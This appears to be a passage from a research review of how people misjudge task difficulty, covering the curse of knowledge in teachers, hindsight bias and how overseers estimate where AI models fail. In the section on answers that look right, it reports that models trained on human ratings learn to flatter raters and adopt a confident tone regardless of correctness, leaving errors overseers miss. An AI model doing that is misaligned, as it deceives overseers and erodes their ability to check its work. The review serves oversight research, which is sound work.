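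A small study of English teachers suggests that training in how students learn may counteract the blind spot. Nathan and colleagues describe Pamela Grossman's 1990 case studies of six teachers who knew literature well. Only three had graduated from a teacher education programme. When the teachers chose readings for an imaginary ninth-grade class, those three took 22% from the literary canon and the rest from books written for teenagers. The other three took 72% from the canon, and Grossman thought they expected students to be as knowledgeable and interested as they remembered being. Choosing books is not quite the same as judging difficulty, and with only six teachers, the difference could easily come from the kind of person who chooses to take a teaching course.

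There is good evidence that many mathematics teachers misjudge which algebra problems are hard. Two studies of trainees link this error to mathematical knowledge, but the evidence that knowledge causes it is much weaker. All these studies used rankings, so they measure only resolution, which is how well teachers distinguish harder problems from easier ones. They don't measure how well teachers estimate the number of students who will succeed.

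### Estimating how many students will succeed

Hellmann and Nückles (2013), in *Expert Blind Spot in Pre-Service and In-Service Mathematics Teachers*, measured how accurately teachers predict students' success. They had 34 trainee teachers and 13 experienced ones (averaging about 13 years of teaching) solve ten ninth-grade mathematics tasks under a time limit. After each task, the teachers estimated how many students in an imaginary class of 30 would solve it. The researchers compared these estimates with the results of 54 real ninth graders.

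Half of the tasks were adapted to help beginners. A problem about angles, for example, had the angle sizes close to the diagram instead of scattered over the page. Other tasks had step-by-step guidance or a worked example. Students solved 51% of the adapted tasks, compared with 44% of the ordinary versions.

Trainees overestimated the students' success by 16 percentage points on the ordinary tasks and 7 points on the improved ones. The second error was smaller only because the students did better on the improved tasks. The trainees expected slightly fewer students to solve the improved tasks (58%) than the ordinary ones (60%), so they missed the benefit of the design. They had also found the improved tasks a little harder to work through. Beginners need the extra guidance, but it gives people who already know a method more to read.

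In both groups, the teachers' estimates of student success were more closely related to how hard they had found each task themselves than to how well the students did. This resembles the heavy reliance on one's own experience that Tullis and Feder found with trivia questions.

Experienced teachers did better on average, overestimating by 6 points on the ordinary tasks and underestimating by less than 1 point on the improved ones. Neither error was statistically significant, and Hellmann and Nückles conclude that experienced teachers have a better idea of what students can do. Thirteen teachers are too few to be confident of this. The data for the ordinary tasks are compatible with an average error between an underestimate of about 5 points and an overestimate of about 16, and the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant.

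The size of the overestimates also depends on how well the 54 students matched the imaginary class, which the researchers described as a mixture of very good, average and very poor students. If the real students were weaker than that, even a perfect judge would have seemed too optimistic. This problem doesn't affect the finding that the trainees failed to see which version was easier, because the same students provided the comparison.

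Other research is mixed on whether teachers overestimate or underestimate how well students will do. Schoolteachers more often overestimate than underestimate their students' performance on standardised tests, but university teachers sometimes expect most of their exam questions to be harder than they turn out to be.

### Judging students instead of problems

A much larger body of research seems to show that teachers are good judges. *Teachers' judgment accuracy* (Kaufmann, 2024) combined 122 studies covering almost 86,000 students and found an average correlation of 0.58 between teachers' judgements of students' academic achievement and the students' results, mostly on tests. Correcting for unreliable measurement raised the correlation to 0.65. If judgements and scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.58 means that a teacher who compares two random students will pick the one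 with the higher score about 70% of the time.

Earlier reviews reached similar results. Kaufmann reports that in 1989 Hoge and Coladarci found a median correlation of 0.66 across 16 studies, and that in 2012 Südkamp and colleagues found a mean of 0.63 and a median of 0.53 across 75 later studies. Individual results in the 2012 review varied widely, from −0.03 to 0.84, according to *Absolute and Relative Judgment Accuracy*. Südkamp and colleagues found that teachers were more accurate when they knew which test the researchers would compare their judgements with, and when they made specific predictions instead of general ratings.

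Like the algebra rankings, these correlations measure resolution, but across students rather than problems. A teacher can be good at ranking students and bad at ranking problems, and so know that Anna will do better than Ben without knowing whether Anna will find the equation or the story harder. The teacher has usually marked both students' work for months, and can rank them from their past results without imagining how either of them thinks.

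Teachers judge students less accurately when they have less direct evidence. For example, they don't routinely test cognitive abilities such as intelligence and creativity. *Accuracy of teachers' judgments of students' cognitive abilities* (Machts, Kaiser and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 33 studies of how well teachers judge these abilities and found an average correlation of 0.43 between teachers' judgments and students' measured abilities.

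Experience seems to help teachers judge students. In *Where experience makes a difference*, experienced teachers judged all five types of student more accurately than novices did. The gap was widest for students who overestimated their own ability, with an average accuracy score of 0.58 for experienced teachers and 0.29 for novices. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that people judge learners less well as they gain expertise. However, years of teaching add knowledge of students as well as of the subject, and only subject knowledge should cause a blind spot.

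### Setting a pass mark

Examiners sometimes have to estimate difficulty before anyone has sat the exam. In the Angoff method, a panel of experts imagines a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The panel averages the estimates for each question and adds up the averages to get the pass mark.

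Suppose an exam has 50 one-mark questions, and the panel estimates that borderline candidates will get 60% of them right on average. The pass mark is then 30. If these candidates actually get only 50% right, they will score about 25 and fail, although by the panel's definition they deserved to pass. The overestimate of 10 percentage points has raised the pass mark by 5 marks.

Errors in opposite directions cancel when the panel adds up its estimates, so the method depends much more on calibration than on resolution.

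In *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty* (1998), James Impara and Barbara Plake tested whether people can make such estimates by asking 26 teachers to predict how their own students would do on each question of a school district's science test. The teachers were not very accurate about their students as a whole, and even less accurate about the borderline students. This casts doubt on the Angoff method, which relies on estimates for borderline candidates and often uses panelists who have never met the examinees.

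More recent figures from England suggest that judges are also only moderately good at telling harder questions from easier ones. *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining* compares the judged difficulty of questions on six GCSE mathematics papers, usually taken at 16, with the average percentage of marks candidates earned on them. Candidates tended to earn lower marks on questions judged harder, but the correlations ranged in strength from only 0.26 to 0.57.

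Even the strongest of these correlations leaves a lot of uncertainty. On one of the two papers with a correlation of 0.57, the questions' average marks had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Predictions based on judged difficulty would still have errors with a standard deviation of about 24 points. On the paper with the weakest correlation, using judged difficulty reduced the standard deviation only from 20.9 points to 20.6, so an examiner would have done almost as well by predicting the same mark for every question.

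### Marking proofs

Knowing the answer can affect marking more directly. A grader who knows how a proof should go may fill in a missing step without noticing the gap, or may fill it in deliberately because the step seems obvious.

Mathematicians don't agree on how much a proof may leave out. For *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Matthew Inglis, Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They disagreed, and applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Most who accepted it did not change their minds when they saw an objection other mathematicians had raised. Some may have filled in the missing justification themselves, or they may just have had a looser standard for what needs justifying.

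David Miller, Nicole Infante and Keith Weber interviewed mathematicians for *How Mathematicians Assign Points to Student Proofs* (2018) and found that they also take into account what they think the student understands. This is reasonable for coursework, where the aim is to find out what someone has learned. But a grader who has to decide whether the proof itself is correct can't give credit for a step just because its author probably knew it.

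Readers' judgments of an argument can also depend on who they think wrote it. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Inglis and Mejía-Ramos showed students and research mathematicians arguments with or without an expert mathematician's name attached. In some cases, both groups found the same argument more persuasive with the name. They rated persuasiveness and did not give marks, so the experiments don't measure how much an expert's name would raise a mark. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos think the name makes a difference only when readers are already unsure about the argument, as a grader might well be when a proof has a gap.

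## How does overseeing a model differ from teaching a student?

Findings about teachers don't apply directly to overseers, although both look at finished work and judge how hard it was to produce. An overseer may know less than the model, has never been anything like it, and gets little feedback about their own mistakes. Training may also have shaped the model's answers to please people like the overseer. Some of these differences should weaken the curse of knowledge, while others give overseers new reasons to misjudge difficulty.

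In most of the relevant experiments, people judged other people. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) wrote in *On the Perception of Difficulty* that research had not yet adequately compared how difficult humans and AI systems find the same task. Applying the experiments' findings to people who oversee models therefore requires some inference.

### When the model knows more

Teachers can suffer from the curse because they know things their students don't. In its research agenda on human supervision, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, assumes instead that the model has more expertise on the task than the people who rate it. An overseer who doesn't know how to make a molecule has no such knowledge to project onto the model.

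This removes one cause of error, but it doesn't make the overseer's estimates accurate. In the puzzle experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, people who hadn't seen the solution still expected solvers to need only two-thirds of the time they took. An overseer could also err in the other direction by assuming that whatever they find hard is hard for the model, and then waste time checking work the model does reliably.

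*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) gives some reason to expect overseers to be too optimistic about a model's abilities. Participants judged themselves, other people and AI agents, and tended to overestimate how well the agents did compared with their own performance. AI systems have improved so much since 2023 that the same expectation may be more accurate now.

The overseer still knows some things that the model doesn't. A chemist may know that the laboratory's only high-pressure reactor is broken, forget that the model doesn't know this, and leave it out of the request. The model then returns a plan that needs the reactor, and the chemist wonders how it could make such an obvious mistake. This is the ordinary curse of knowledge, and the findings from laboratory studies should apply with little change. The prediction that the curse disappears when the model knows more comes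 from the definition of the bias, not from an experiment on overseers.

### Judging a solver unlike oneself

Teachers were once students themselves, so they have memories, though perhaps poor ones, of learning the same subject in roughly the same way. Overseers have no comparable memories to draw on because they have never been language models.

People can sometimes allow for such differences. *Perspective-taking and hindsight bias* (Hom, 2022) describes a 2021 study by Son and colleagues in which adults learned what a distorted picture showed and then judged when someone else would recognise it. They showed the usual bias when the other person was a peer, but they expected a third-grade child to need longer than they themselves had needed. If overseers thought of models as very different from themselves, the curse might weaken or even reverse.

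But people seem to overestimate how similar models are to them. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people made decisions, such as how to divide money, and predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf. Researchers compared the average prediction with what people chose themselves and what the model chose. Overall, participants overestimated how similar the model's choices were to human ones. These decisions had no right answers, though, so the experiment doesn't show that people expect models to struggle with the same problems they do.

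*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* found that participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence against it. The assumption works fairly well for people, since a chemist who can plan a long synthesis can almost certainly balance an equation. An overseer who assumes the same of a model will stop checking the simple steps after seeing it do something impressive.

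This kind of mistake probably harms resolution more than calibration, because it misleads the overseer about which tasks are hard for the model. The amount of harm depends on difficulty concordance.

### Learning from mistakes

Teachers set and mark tests, so they regularly find out what each student got wrong, whereas overseers often never learn whether an output was right. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs contain a serious error, and an overseer thoroughly checks one output in ten, chosen at random. The overseer will find about one error in every 500 outputs, which is too few to learn which kinds of task cause trouble. UK AISI is also concerned that auditors who see almost only good work will struggle to stay attentive.

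Undetected errors also make the overseer's experience misleading. If a chemist approves a flawed plan and nobody tries it in the laboratory, the chemist will remember it as a success and may approve similar plans more readily. A teacher who marks carelessly has the same problem, but will probably find out when the class fails the next exam.

Even good feedback soon goes out of date, because developers replace their models within months. In the comparison of synthesis planners by Xie and colleagues, an overseer who had learned that most of GPT-5.6 Sol's routes fail the audit would greatly overestimate how hard the task is for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has specialised tools. We would expect the curse of knowledge to cause the opposite error. Teachers rarely face this problem, since next year's ninth graders will probably struggle with much the same equations as this year's.

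More feedback wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Lifting the curse of knowing*, Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2021) gave some participants feedback on how accurately they had judged another person's perspective, and gave others narrative feedback. Both groups corrected the judgement they had just made, but only the narrative feedback reduced bias in later judgements. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, participants who observed AI agents never fully learned the agents' strengths and weaknesses. These experiments show that people can be slow to learn from feedback about others, including AI systems, but the claim that overseers learn more slowly than teachers is a further inference.

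### Answers that look right

Students who find a problem hard often show it. Many of Koedinger and Nathan's students, for example, left algebra equations blank. Models give fewer such signs. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's invalid synthesis routes were complete.

Training can make the remaining signs harder to see. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note that models trained on human ratings often tell users what they want to hear. They add that people's known biases affect these ratings, but that few researchers have applied the literature on those biases to how people evaluate open-ended text.

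Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and raters notice 70 of them. The raters mark those down, and training eliminates 60. They reward the 30 they missed as if those answers were correct, so training leaves them in place. The model now gives only 40 wrong answers, but raters miss 30 of them, so the share of errors they miss has risen from 30% to 75%. An overseer who remembers how easy the old errors were to notice will underestimate how hard the remaining ones are to find.

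The example assumes that ratings are the only training signal. If developers also reward the model for programs that pass tests or proofs that pass a computer check, training can remove errors that raters would miss. The problem should therefore be worst for work with no automatic check, such as advice or an untested synthesis plan.

Training on ratings could also make an overseer's usual cues less useful. UK AISI notes that non-experts can judge whether a human expert is trustworthy from surface features such as tone and confidence, and asks whether similar signals exist for models. If raters reward a confident tone, a model may learn to use it whether or not its answer is right. Students learn to please examiners too, but they don't adjust their tone over thousands of rounds of marking.

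### Can reading the answer create the curse?

An overseer may know less than the model at first, but after reading a clear answer, they know it too, and the problem may start to look easy.

Several experiments show that this happens when people read solutions to the kinds of problems students are given. Hom, Ciaramitaro and Valentine (2012), in *I Knew-It-All-Along, Just Not on My Own*, randomly assigned students either to work through the steps of a t-test (a common statistical calculation) or to see the steps with the correct answers filled in. Those who saw the answers rated the steps as easier and thought they would have had a better chance of getting them right. This shows that reading a solution and working it out can leave people with different impressions of the same problem. It doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, since doing a t-test by hand might make it seem harder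 than it is.

Seeing an answer can also make it seem more foreseeable to other people. Hom had 183 students judge five anagrams, such as "rapty" for "party", either with or without the answers. Those who saw the answers found the solutions more foreseeable, to about the same degree for themselves as for Matthew, an imaginary student. Telling them to ignore the answers made no difference. They also rated some of their judgements about Matthew as more accurate than the other students did, so they were unlikely to notice their mistake.

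Ash and Wiley (2008), in *Hindsight Bias in Insight and Mathematical Problem Solving*, tested whether learning the solution can change how people remember a problem they failed to solve. Students marked a 7.3 cm line to rate how likely they were to solve each of eight problems within three minutes. Four were insight problems and four were multi-step mathematical problems. The students tried all eight, and an experimenter then explained each solution in about a minute. A week later, the students tried to reproduce their original marks.

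When students had failed an insight problem and been given an explanation, they remembered their mark as 0.66 cm closer to "very likely" than it had been. In a second experiment without explanations, students who had failed an insight problem remembered being less confident than they had been. Failure alone seems to have made these problems look harder in retrospect, and the explanation more than reversed this. The comparison is between two separate groups, with only 25 and 30 students in the analysis. For failed mathematical problems, the shift after an explanation was 0.36 cm and not statistically significant, but the data don't rule out an effect as large as the one for insight problems.

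The students also rated how important each part of a problem would be for solving it. Their memory of these ratings shifted significantly toward the correct solution only for insight problems they had solved themselves. So an explanation may not change how people see a problem's structure, even when it leaves them feeling that they could have solved it.

Trying a problem first seems to offer some protection against the curse of knowledge. *GTIDHNIHS* (an anagram of "hindsight"; Hom and Ciaramitaro, 2001) found that people who saw the solutions to anagrams thought they were easier if they had not worked on anagrams themselves. In *How Difficult Was It?* (Moroshkina, Savina and colleagues, 2022), 120 people had a minute to find a word that linked three others, such as "bitter" for the Russian words for chocolate, truth and sorry. When they failed, they were shown the answer, but they still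 called most of these puzzles difficult (63% after a wrong answer and 75% after no answer), compared with 23% of the puzzles they solved. An overseer who goes straight to the model's answer doesn't have this experience of failing.

Some of the answers gave participants a sudden feeling of understanding, an "Aha". When this happened on a puzzle they had failed, they were less likely to call it difficult than an equally hard puzzle whose answer gave no "Aha". The answer may have made the puzzle seem easier, or participants may have felt an "Aha" mainly when they were already close to solving it. The feeling is some evidence that an answer is correct, since participants reported it for 56% of their own correct answers and only 16% of their wrong ones. It may not distinguish a model's correct answers from its wrong ones as well, especially if training has made both easy to read.

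A model's finished answer should strengthen the effect because it usually leaves out the dead ends, which tends to make it simple, coherent and easy to process. According to *Complexity in simulation-based education*, hindsight bias increases when an explanation has these features. Birch, Brosseau-Liard and colleagues (2017), in *A ‘curse of knowledge’ in the absence of knowledge?*, argue that people mistake this ease of processing for a sign that many others know something. On this view, an overseer might develop the curse of knowledge merely because an answer feels familiar.

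Overseers may feel that they understand an answer without reading it closely. In the four experiments in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, people rated their own understanding of a new natural phenomenon more highly when they heard that scientists understood it, even though they received no explanation. This didn't happen when the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. A model that will explain any step on request could have the same effect, though this extrapolates from scientists to models.

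The bias might also grow with time. Tullis and Feder expect people to become more biased in estimating what others know once they forget that they only learned the answer during the experiment. An overseer who has read hundreds of a model's plans may likewise start to think its methods are common knowledge.

Seeing an answer can sometimes make a task look hard. A chemist who sees an unfamiliar enzyme in a plan may conclude that the step was difficult, just as an obscure trivia answer can make the question seem difficult. Readers are more likely to underestimate the difficulty when each step is easy to follow but was hard to think of. There is fairly good evidence, some of it from randomised experiments, that such solutions look easier to people who have read them. The evidence that readers then overestimate a model's chance of success is indirect, because these experiments asked participants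 about themselves or another person, not a model.

### Experts who have forgotten more than they think

Experts can also overestimate what they are able to check. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) asked people how well they could explain various topics, then had them write full explanations. Expertise made people more confident, but after writing the explanations, they were surprised by how limited their understanding was.

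People with more education accurately judged their ability on topics they knew only from everyday life, but even they overrated themselves on topics from their own college major. Fisher and Keil argue that this was because they didn't realise how much detail they had forgotten.

People can also overestimate how much they themselves still know, whereas the curse of knowledge is an error about what others know. A chemist who studied enzymes 15 years ago may feel qualified to approve the enzyme step in a plan, and notice the gap in their knowledge only when they try to write down why the enzyme would accept this particular molecule. Someone who feels able to explain a step will probably also feel able to check it quickly, and so underestimate how hard it is to check.

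That last step is an inference, since Fisher and Keil measured people's confidence in explaining, not their success at checking. A college major is also a weak form of expertise, because many graduates never use their subject again. A chemist who works with enzymes every week has had less chance to forget the details.

### What to expect from each overseer

The table applies these findings to the four positions an overseer may be in. "Too low" means the overseer thinks the task is easier than it is. The evidence on solving difficulty is weaker for models in every row, because it comes mainly from judgements about human solvers.

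| Overseer's position | Expected error in solving difficulty | Expected error in checking difficulty | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could do the task unaided | Too low for steps that have become automatic; poor ranking if the model fails in unfamiliar ways | Too low where the overseer has forgotten details | Moderate for solving, from teachers and trainees; weak for checking, extrapolated from Fisher and Keil |
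| Has received the answer | Too low, especially when the solution looks obvious; an obscure answer may improve the ranking | Too low if the overseer expects every good answer to resemble the reference answer | Strong for solving, from controlled experiments; deduced for checking |
| Could not find the answer but can check it | Too low after a quick, successful check | Small if the test is reliable | Moderate for solving, from people who read solutions; deduced for checking |
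| Can neither do nor check the task | Could be too high before reading the answer; likely to fall after a clear explanation | Too low if the explanation creates a false sense of understanding | Weak for both |

The first row may be too pessimistic about experts, because they also know which steps usually go wrong. An experienced chemist has seen many reactions fail and can go straight to the step where a reagent is likely to attack the wrong part of the molecule. Tullis and Feder similarly write that teachers who can predict what their students know can adapt their teaching to it. They cite a 2013 study by Sadler and colleagues both for this claim and as evidence that teachers overestimate what students know. The two claims are compatible, since a teacher can be too optimistic about a whole class and still know which topic will confuse it.

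This knowledge is more useful with a model when it is about the subject than when it is about students. A chemistry teacher may know that students often forget to protect a reactive group before the next step, but a model might never make that mistake. A chemist who knows that a certain reaction often gives the wrong product can check for that problem in any plan that includes the reaction, whether a person or a model wrote it. Experts are therefore probably better at judging where to look for an error in a finished plan than at estimating how likely the model was to make one.

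## Does what people find hard predict where AI models fail?

Models usually fail more often on tasks that people find harder, but the relationship is loose. They still get some easy tasks wrong, and on some tests the best models now solve most of the problems that people can't. An overseer's sense of difficulty can therefore help them choose which outputs to check first, but it is a poor guide to how many errors there will be or which outputs are safe to leave unchecked.

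### Difficulty on a scale from 0 to 100

A large test published in *Nature* is now mainly of historical interest, because its models date from 2020 to 2023. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. (They are a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who studied how models check answers.) They used five sets of tasks:

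| Task set | What the model had to do | Basis of the difficulty score | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries | 3,142 |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters | 1,570 |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is | 2,341 |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's difficulty ratings | 1,544 |
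| Transformations | Rearrange or edit information, such as a conference schedule | Amount of text and of change needed | 730 |

Carries and letters are not comparable, so the researchers needed a common scale. They asked participants, most of them not experts, how likely people were to fail sample items. For each task set except science, they then picked the measurable feature that best matched these expectations. They fitted an S-shaped curve to convert that feature into a score from 0 to 100, which is the percentage of people the participants would expect to fail.

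Unscrambling "efe", for example, scores 18, "ngiotuq" scores 50, and a jumbled 16-letter word scores 97. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35. These scores are expectations, not measured failure rates, so they could be too high or too low. But they are the right thing to test here, since overseers also have to rely on how hard a task seems.

Each model received every item in 15 wordings, which produced about 4.2 million responses. A program sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", meaning the model declined to answer or wrote something that wasn't an answer.

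### Fewer errors on easy items, but never none

Models were correct less often as the difficulty score rose. The correlations were high for every model family and task set except BLOOM on addition. People's expectations therefore had good resolution, at least over a range from three-letter anagrams to 100-digit sums.

Even so, there was almost no level of difficulty at which an overseer could safely stop checking. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the easiest level, once scores on the science questions were adjusted for lucky guesses. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones.

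Model failures can correlate strongly with human difficulty even when a model makes many errors on easy items, so Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty concordance separately. This measure is highest when a model solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. Suppose two models each solve half of a set of tasks. Across five levels of increasing human difficulty, one model solves 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the tasks, and the other solves 100%, 100%, 50%, 0% and 0%. Both models do worse as difficulty rises, but only the second has a clear boundary, below which an overseer can trust it and above which it is useless. The second model therefore scores higher on concordance.

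Models trained to follow instructions were correct more often than the raw versions, but they had lower concordance. Low concordance isn't necessarily bad, since a model that got 99% of items right at every difficulty level would have almost none and would need little checking. But the models in this study were far less accurate than that, so their low concordance meant they made errors that an overseer had no reason to expect.

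The models also didn't flag the items they were likely to get wrong. Early models often gave no usable answer, which made the failure obvious, while GPT-4 almost always answered. As the items got harder, non-answers rarely increased faster than errors.

### Wrong answers that people accepted

In a second survey, the same researchers showed people the models' outputs and asked them to mark each one as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The researchers were most interested in wrong answers that people marked as correct.

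Overseers could rely on their sense of difficulty only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where models made few errors and people caught most of them. Both tasks are simple to check. Anyone can compare the letters of a proposed word with those in the puzzle, even if they couldn't have found the word themselves. In the other task sets, people accepted wrong answers too often at every level of difficulty.

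More surprisingly, people didn't reject more answers on harder items. The researchers say participants could recognise the hard items, on which models made more errors, but still often accepted wrong answers to them. They interpret this as over-reliance on the models. Participants may not have known enough to call an answer to a hard item wrong, but they could have chosen "unsure".

This is a problem for any plan to improve oversight only by improving people's estimates of difficulty. Knowing that a question is hard doesn't help an overseer who accepts a fluent answer to it anyway.

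### What newer models find hard

None of the models in the *Nature* study used external tools or the long chains of reasoning that are now standard. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that what people find hard still helps predict where newer models fail, but how much it helps varies greatly by task.

The clearest results for a strong recent model come from Dutch word puzzles. For *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote puzzles with three clues pointing to the same word. In one puzzle, the clues are a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. The answer is *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname, a drink like eggnog and the Dutch word for a lawyer. Three native speakers attempted each of the 200 test puzzles, and 54% of their answers were correct.

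The table shows how often two OpenAI models solved the puzzles, grouped by how many of the three people had solved them.

| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 31.8% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 45.4% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 62.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 78.1% | 95.3% |

An overseer who assumed that GPT-5.6 Sol fails wherever people fail would expect it to miss all 43 puzzles in the top row. It missed about 12, so human difficulty is a very badly calibrated estimate of the model's failure rate.

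Human difficulty still helps predict which puzzles a model will fail. GPT-5.6 Sol was about six times as likely to fail a puzzle that none of three people solved as one that all three solved, compared with about three times for GPT-4o. The 43 puzzles that nobody solved make up just over a fifth of the test and contain about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors, but only a third of GPT-4o's. For an overseer with time to check a fifth of the answers, human difficulty was therefore more useful with the stronger model. The other half of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors were on puzzles that at least one person solved, and nearly 5% of its answers were wrong even on the puzzles that all three solved.

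These figures use people's actual success, which an overseer usually has to guess. The groups are also rough because each puzzle had only three attempts. A fair number of Dutch speakers would probably solve some of the 43 puzzles.

The relationship is weaker in another word game, the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, where players get seven letters and list as many words as they can, each containing one particular letter. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compared results from 10,000 players per puzzle with those of 39 model configurations. The correlation between how often people missed a word and how often a model did ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model. It was highest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, which also performed best at the game.

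The models almost always missed some words that nearly every player found. On average, 91% of players found "data", but the model configurations missed it 94% of the time. They missed "papa", "ammo" and "illicit" at similar rates. Tuck and Verma suspect that models are less likely to produce words with unusual or repeated letter patterns when there is no surrounding sentence for context, but they did not test this explanation.

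The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because players could use hints such as a list of the words' first two letters. Also, 30 of the 39 configurations were versions of Qwen3, the weakest family in the test. But weak models can't be the whole explanation. Even if every Qwen3 configuration had missed "data" every time, the other nine must have missed it in most of their attempts for the average miss rate to reach 94%. An overseer would have trouble noticing such a failure, because omitting a word doesn't add anything incorrect to the output.

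### When the topic matters more than the level

How hard people find a question can also stop predicting a model's errors when the model knows little about the topic. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 open-weight models on 8,640 French quiz questions covering 288 topics. Each question had four options and was labelled beginner, confirmed or expert. On average, the models got 60% of beginner questions right, 52% of confirmed ones and 48% of expert ones, so overall, harder labels did predict more errors.

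On the six topics where models did worst, however, they scored close to the 25% that guessing would achieve, even on beginner questions. Five French speakers who answered the same questions did better than the models, and their scores fell gradually from beginner to expert level. On the six topics where the models did best, they outscored the French speakers.

The result is flat partly because the researchers picked the topics with the lowest scores, and a model that is already guessing on beginner questions can't do much worse on expert ones. Five people are also too few to show much about human performance, and the study included no closed models such as GPT or Claude. Still, the result points to a real risk. A quiz fan who knows that a question about a popular film is easy may assume that a model will get it right. Only 4 of the 30 models correctly identified what is on the pin that a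 merchant gives Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, while all 30 gave the correct diameter of a golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India.

An overseer may therefore find it more useful to consider whether the model's training data is likely to cover the subject than how advanced the question is. A chemist, for example, could check a short synthesis that depends on an obscure enzyme more carefully than a long one that uses well-documented reactions.

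Other cues can mislead because they describe how hard a text is to read, not how hard the task is. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) measured sentence length, rare words, grammatical complexity and readability in a task where a model decides how two sentences are logically related. Each had at most a negligible correlation with how hard an item was for three older models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) to learn, and together they explained less than 10% of the variation. Disagreement among the people who labelled the items did predict which ones were hard for the models.

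This doesn't contradict the result for anagrams, where length predicted errors well. Extra letters make an anagram harder to solve, but extra words don't necessarily make a logical relationship less clear. The study covers only old models and one dataset, but it suggests that an overseer should be wary of assuming that a technical-looking answer is difficult. If several colleagues disagree about the right answer, that is probably a better warning.

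### Experts' difficulty ratings

Most people in these studies were not specialists. Two 2026 benchmarks compare models' results with ratings from experts, who are closer to the overseers developers would want for technical work.

Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested eight AI assistants on 110 questions about the EU's AI Act. Experts wrote the questions and reference answers, listed the points a correct answer had to include, and rated each question as easy, medium or hard. They were therefore like an overseer who already has the answer.

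The assistants left out or got wrong at least one required point in 17% of their answers to easy questions, 16% to medium ones and 31% to hard ones. The correlation between rated difficulty and fully correct answers was −0.24 and statistically significant. The experts' ratings therefore predicted errors, but only weakly, and did not distinguish easy questions from medium ones.

But most of this relationship seems to come from the number of points an answer had to include. Easy questions had 1.8 required points on average and hard ones 3.7, and each point is another chance to fail. An assistant with a 10% chance of missing each point on any question would fail about 17% of easy questions and 32% of hard ones. The real assistants missed 13% of the required points on easy questions and 13% on hard ones. Once the researchers controlled for the number of points, the correlation was no longer significant.

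The ratings still have some practical value, because an answer with more parts is more likely to contain a mistake. But an overseer could get much of the same information by counting the parts. The ratings may also partly reflect how AI models performed, because the experts could watch models attempt the questions while they were still writing them.

The results are more favourable to experts in *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. Experts rated how difficult and how feasible each prediction was. Models were more accurate on the tasks that experts rated as less difficult and more feasible, and the experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. An expert may be able to tell when the available information doesn't determine the result, which would make the task hard for any solver.

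### What people infer from one success or failure

Overseers also learn what to expect from a model by watching it work. A chemist who has seen it plan one synthesis well will have some expectation of how well it will plan the next.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) argues that people judge AI models as they judge other people, by assuming that each solver has a general level of ability and that each task is equally hard for everyone. Under these assumptions, failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability, and succeeding at a hard one is strong evidence of high ability.

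Suppose a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong solver fails 2% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a weak solver fails 20% and 90%. If the solver fails an easy task, the probability that it is weak rises from 50% to 91%. If it fails a hard task, the probability rises only to 60%. This reasoning is sound when the same tasks are easy or hard for both the solver and the person judging it. If a task is easy for the judge but hard for the solver, the judge will give a failure far too much weight, putting the probability at 91% when it should be 60%.

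To test this, the researchers collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured how many people failed each one. People got 67% of the answers right on average, and ChatGPT 3.5 got 82%. How hard people found a problem did not correlate with whether the model solved it. The *Nature* study found high correlations, and the difference may be because school problems cover a much narrower range of difficulty than sums of up to 100 digits.

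Participants then earned money for predicting whether ChatGPT or a random person would solve a problem. Their confidence in both fell as problems became harder for people, with a regression coefficient of −0.65 for human solvers and −0.32 for ChatGPT. The correct coefficient for ChatGPT was close to zero, so participants allowed for only about half of the difference between ChatGPT and people. They also lost more confidence in a solver after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and gained more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

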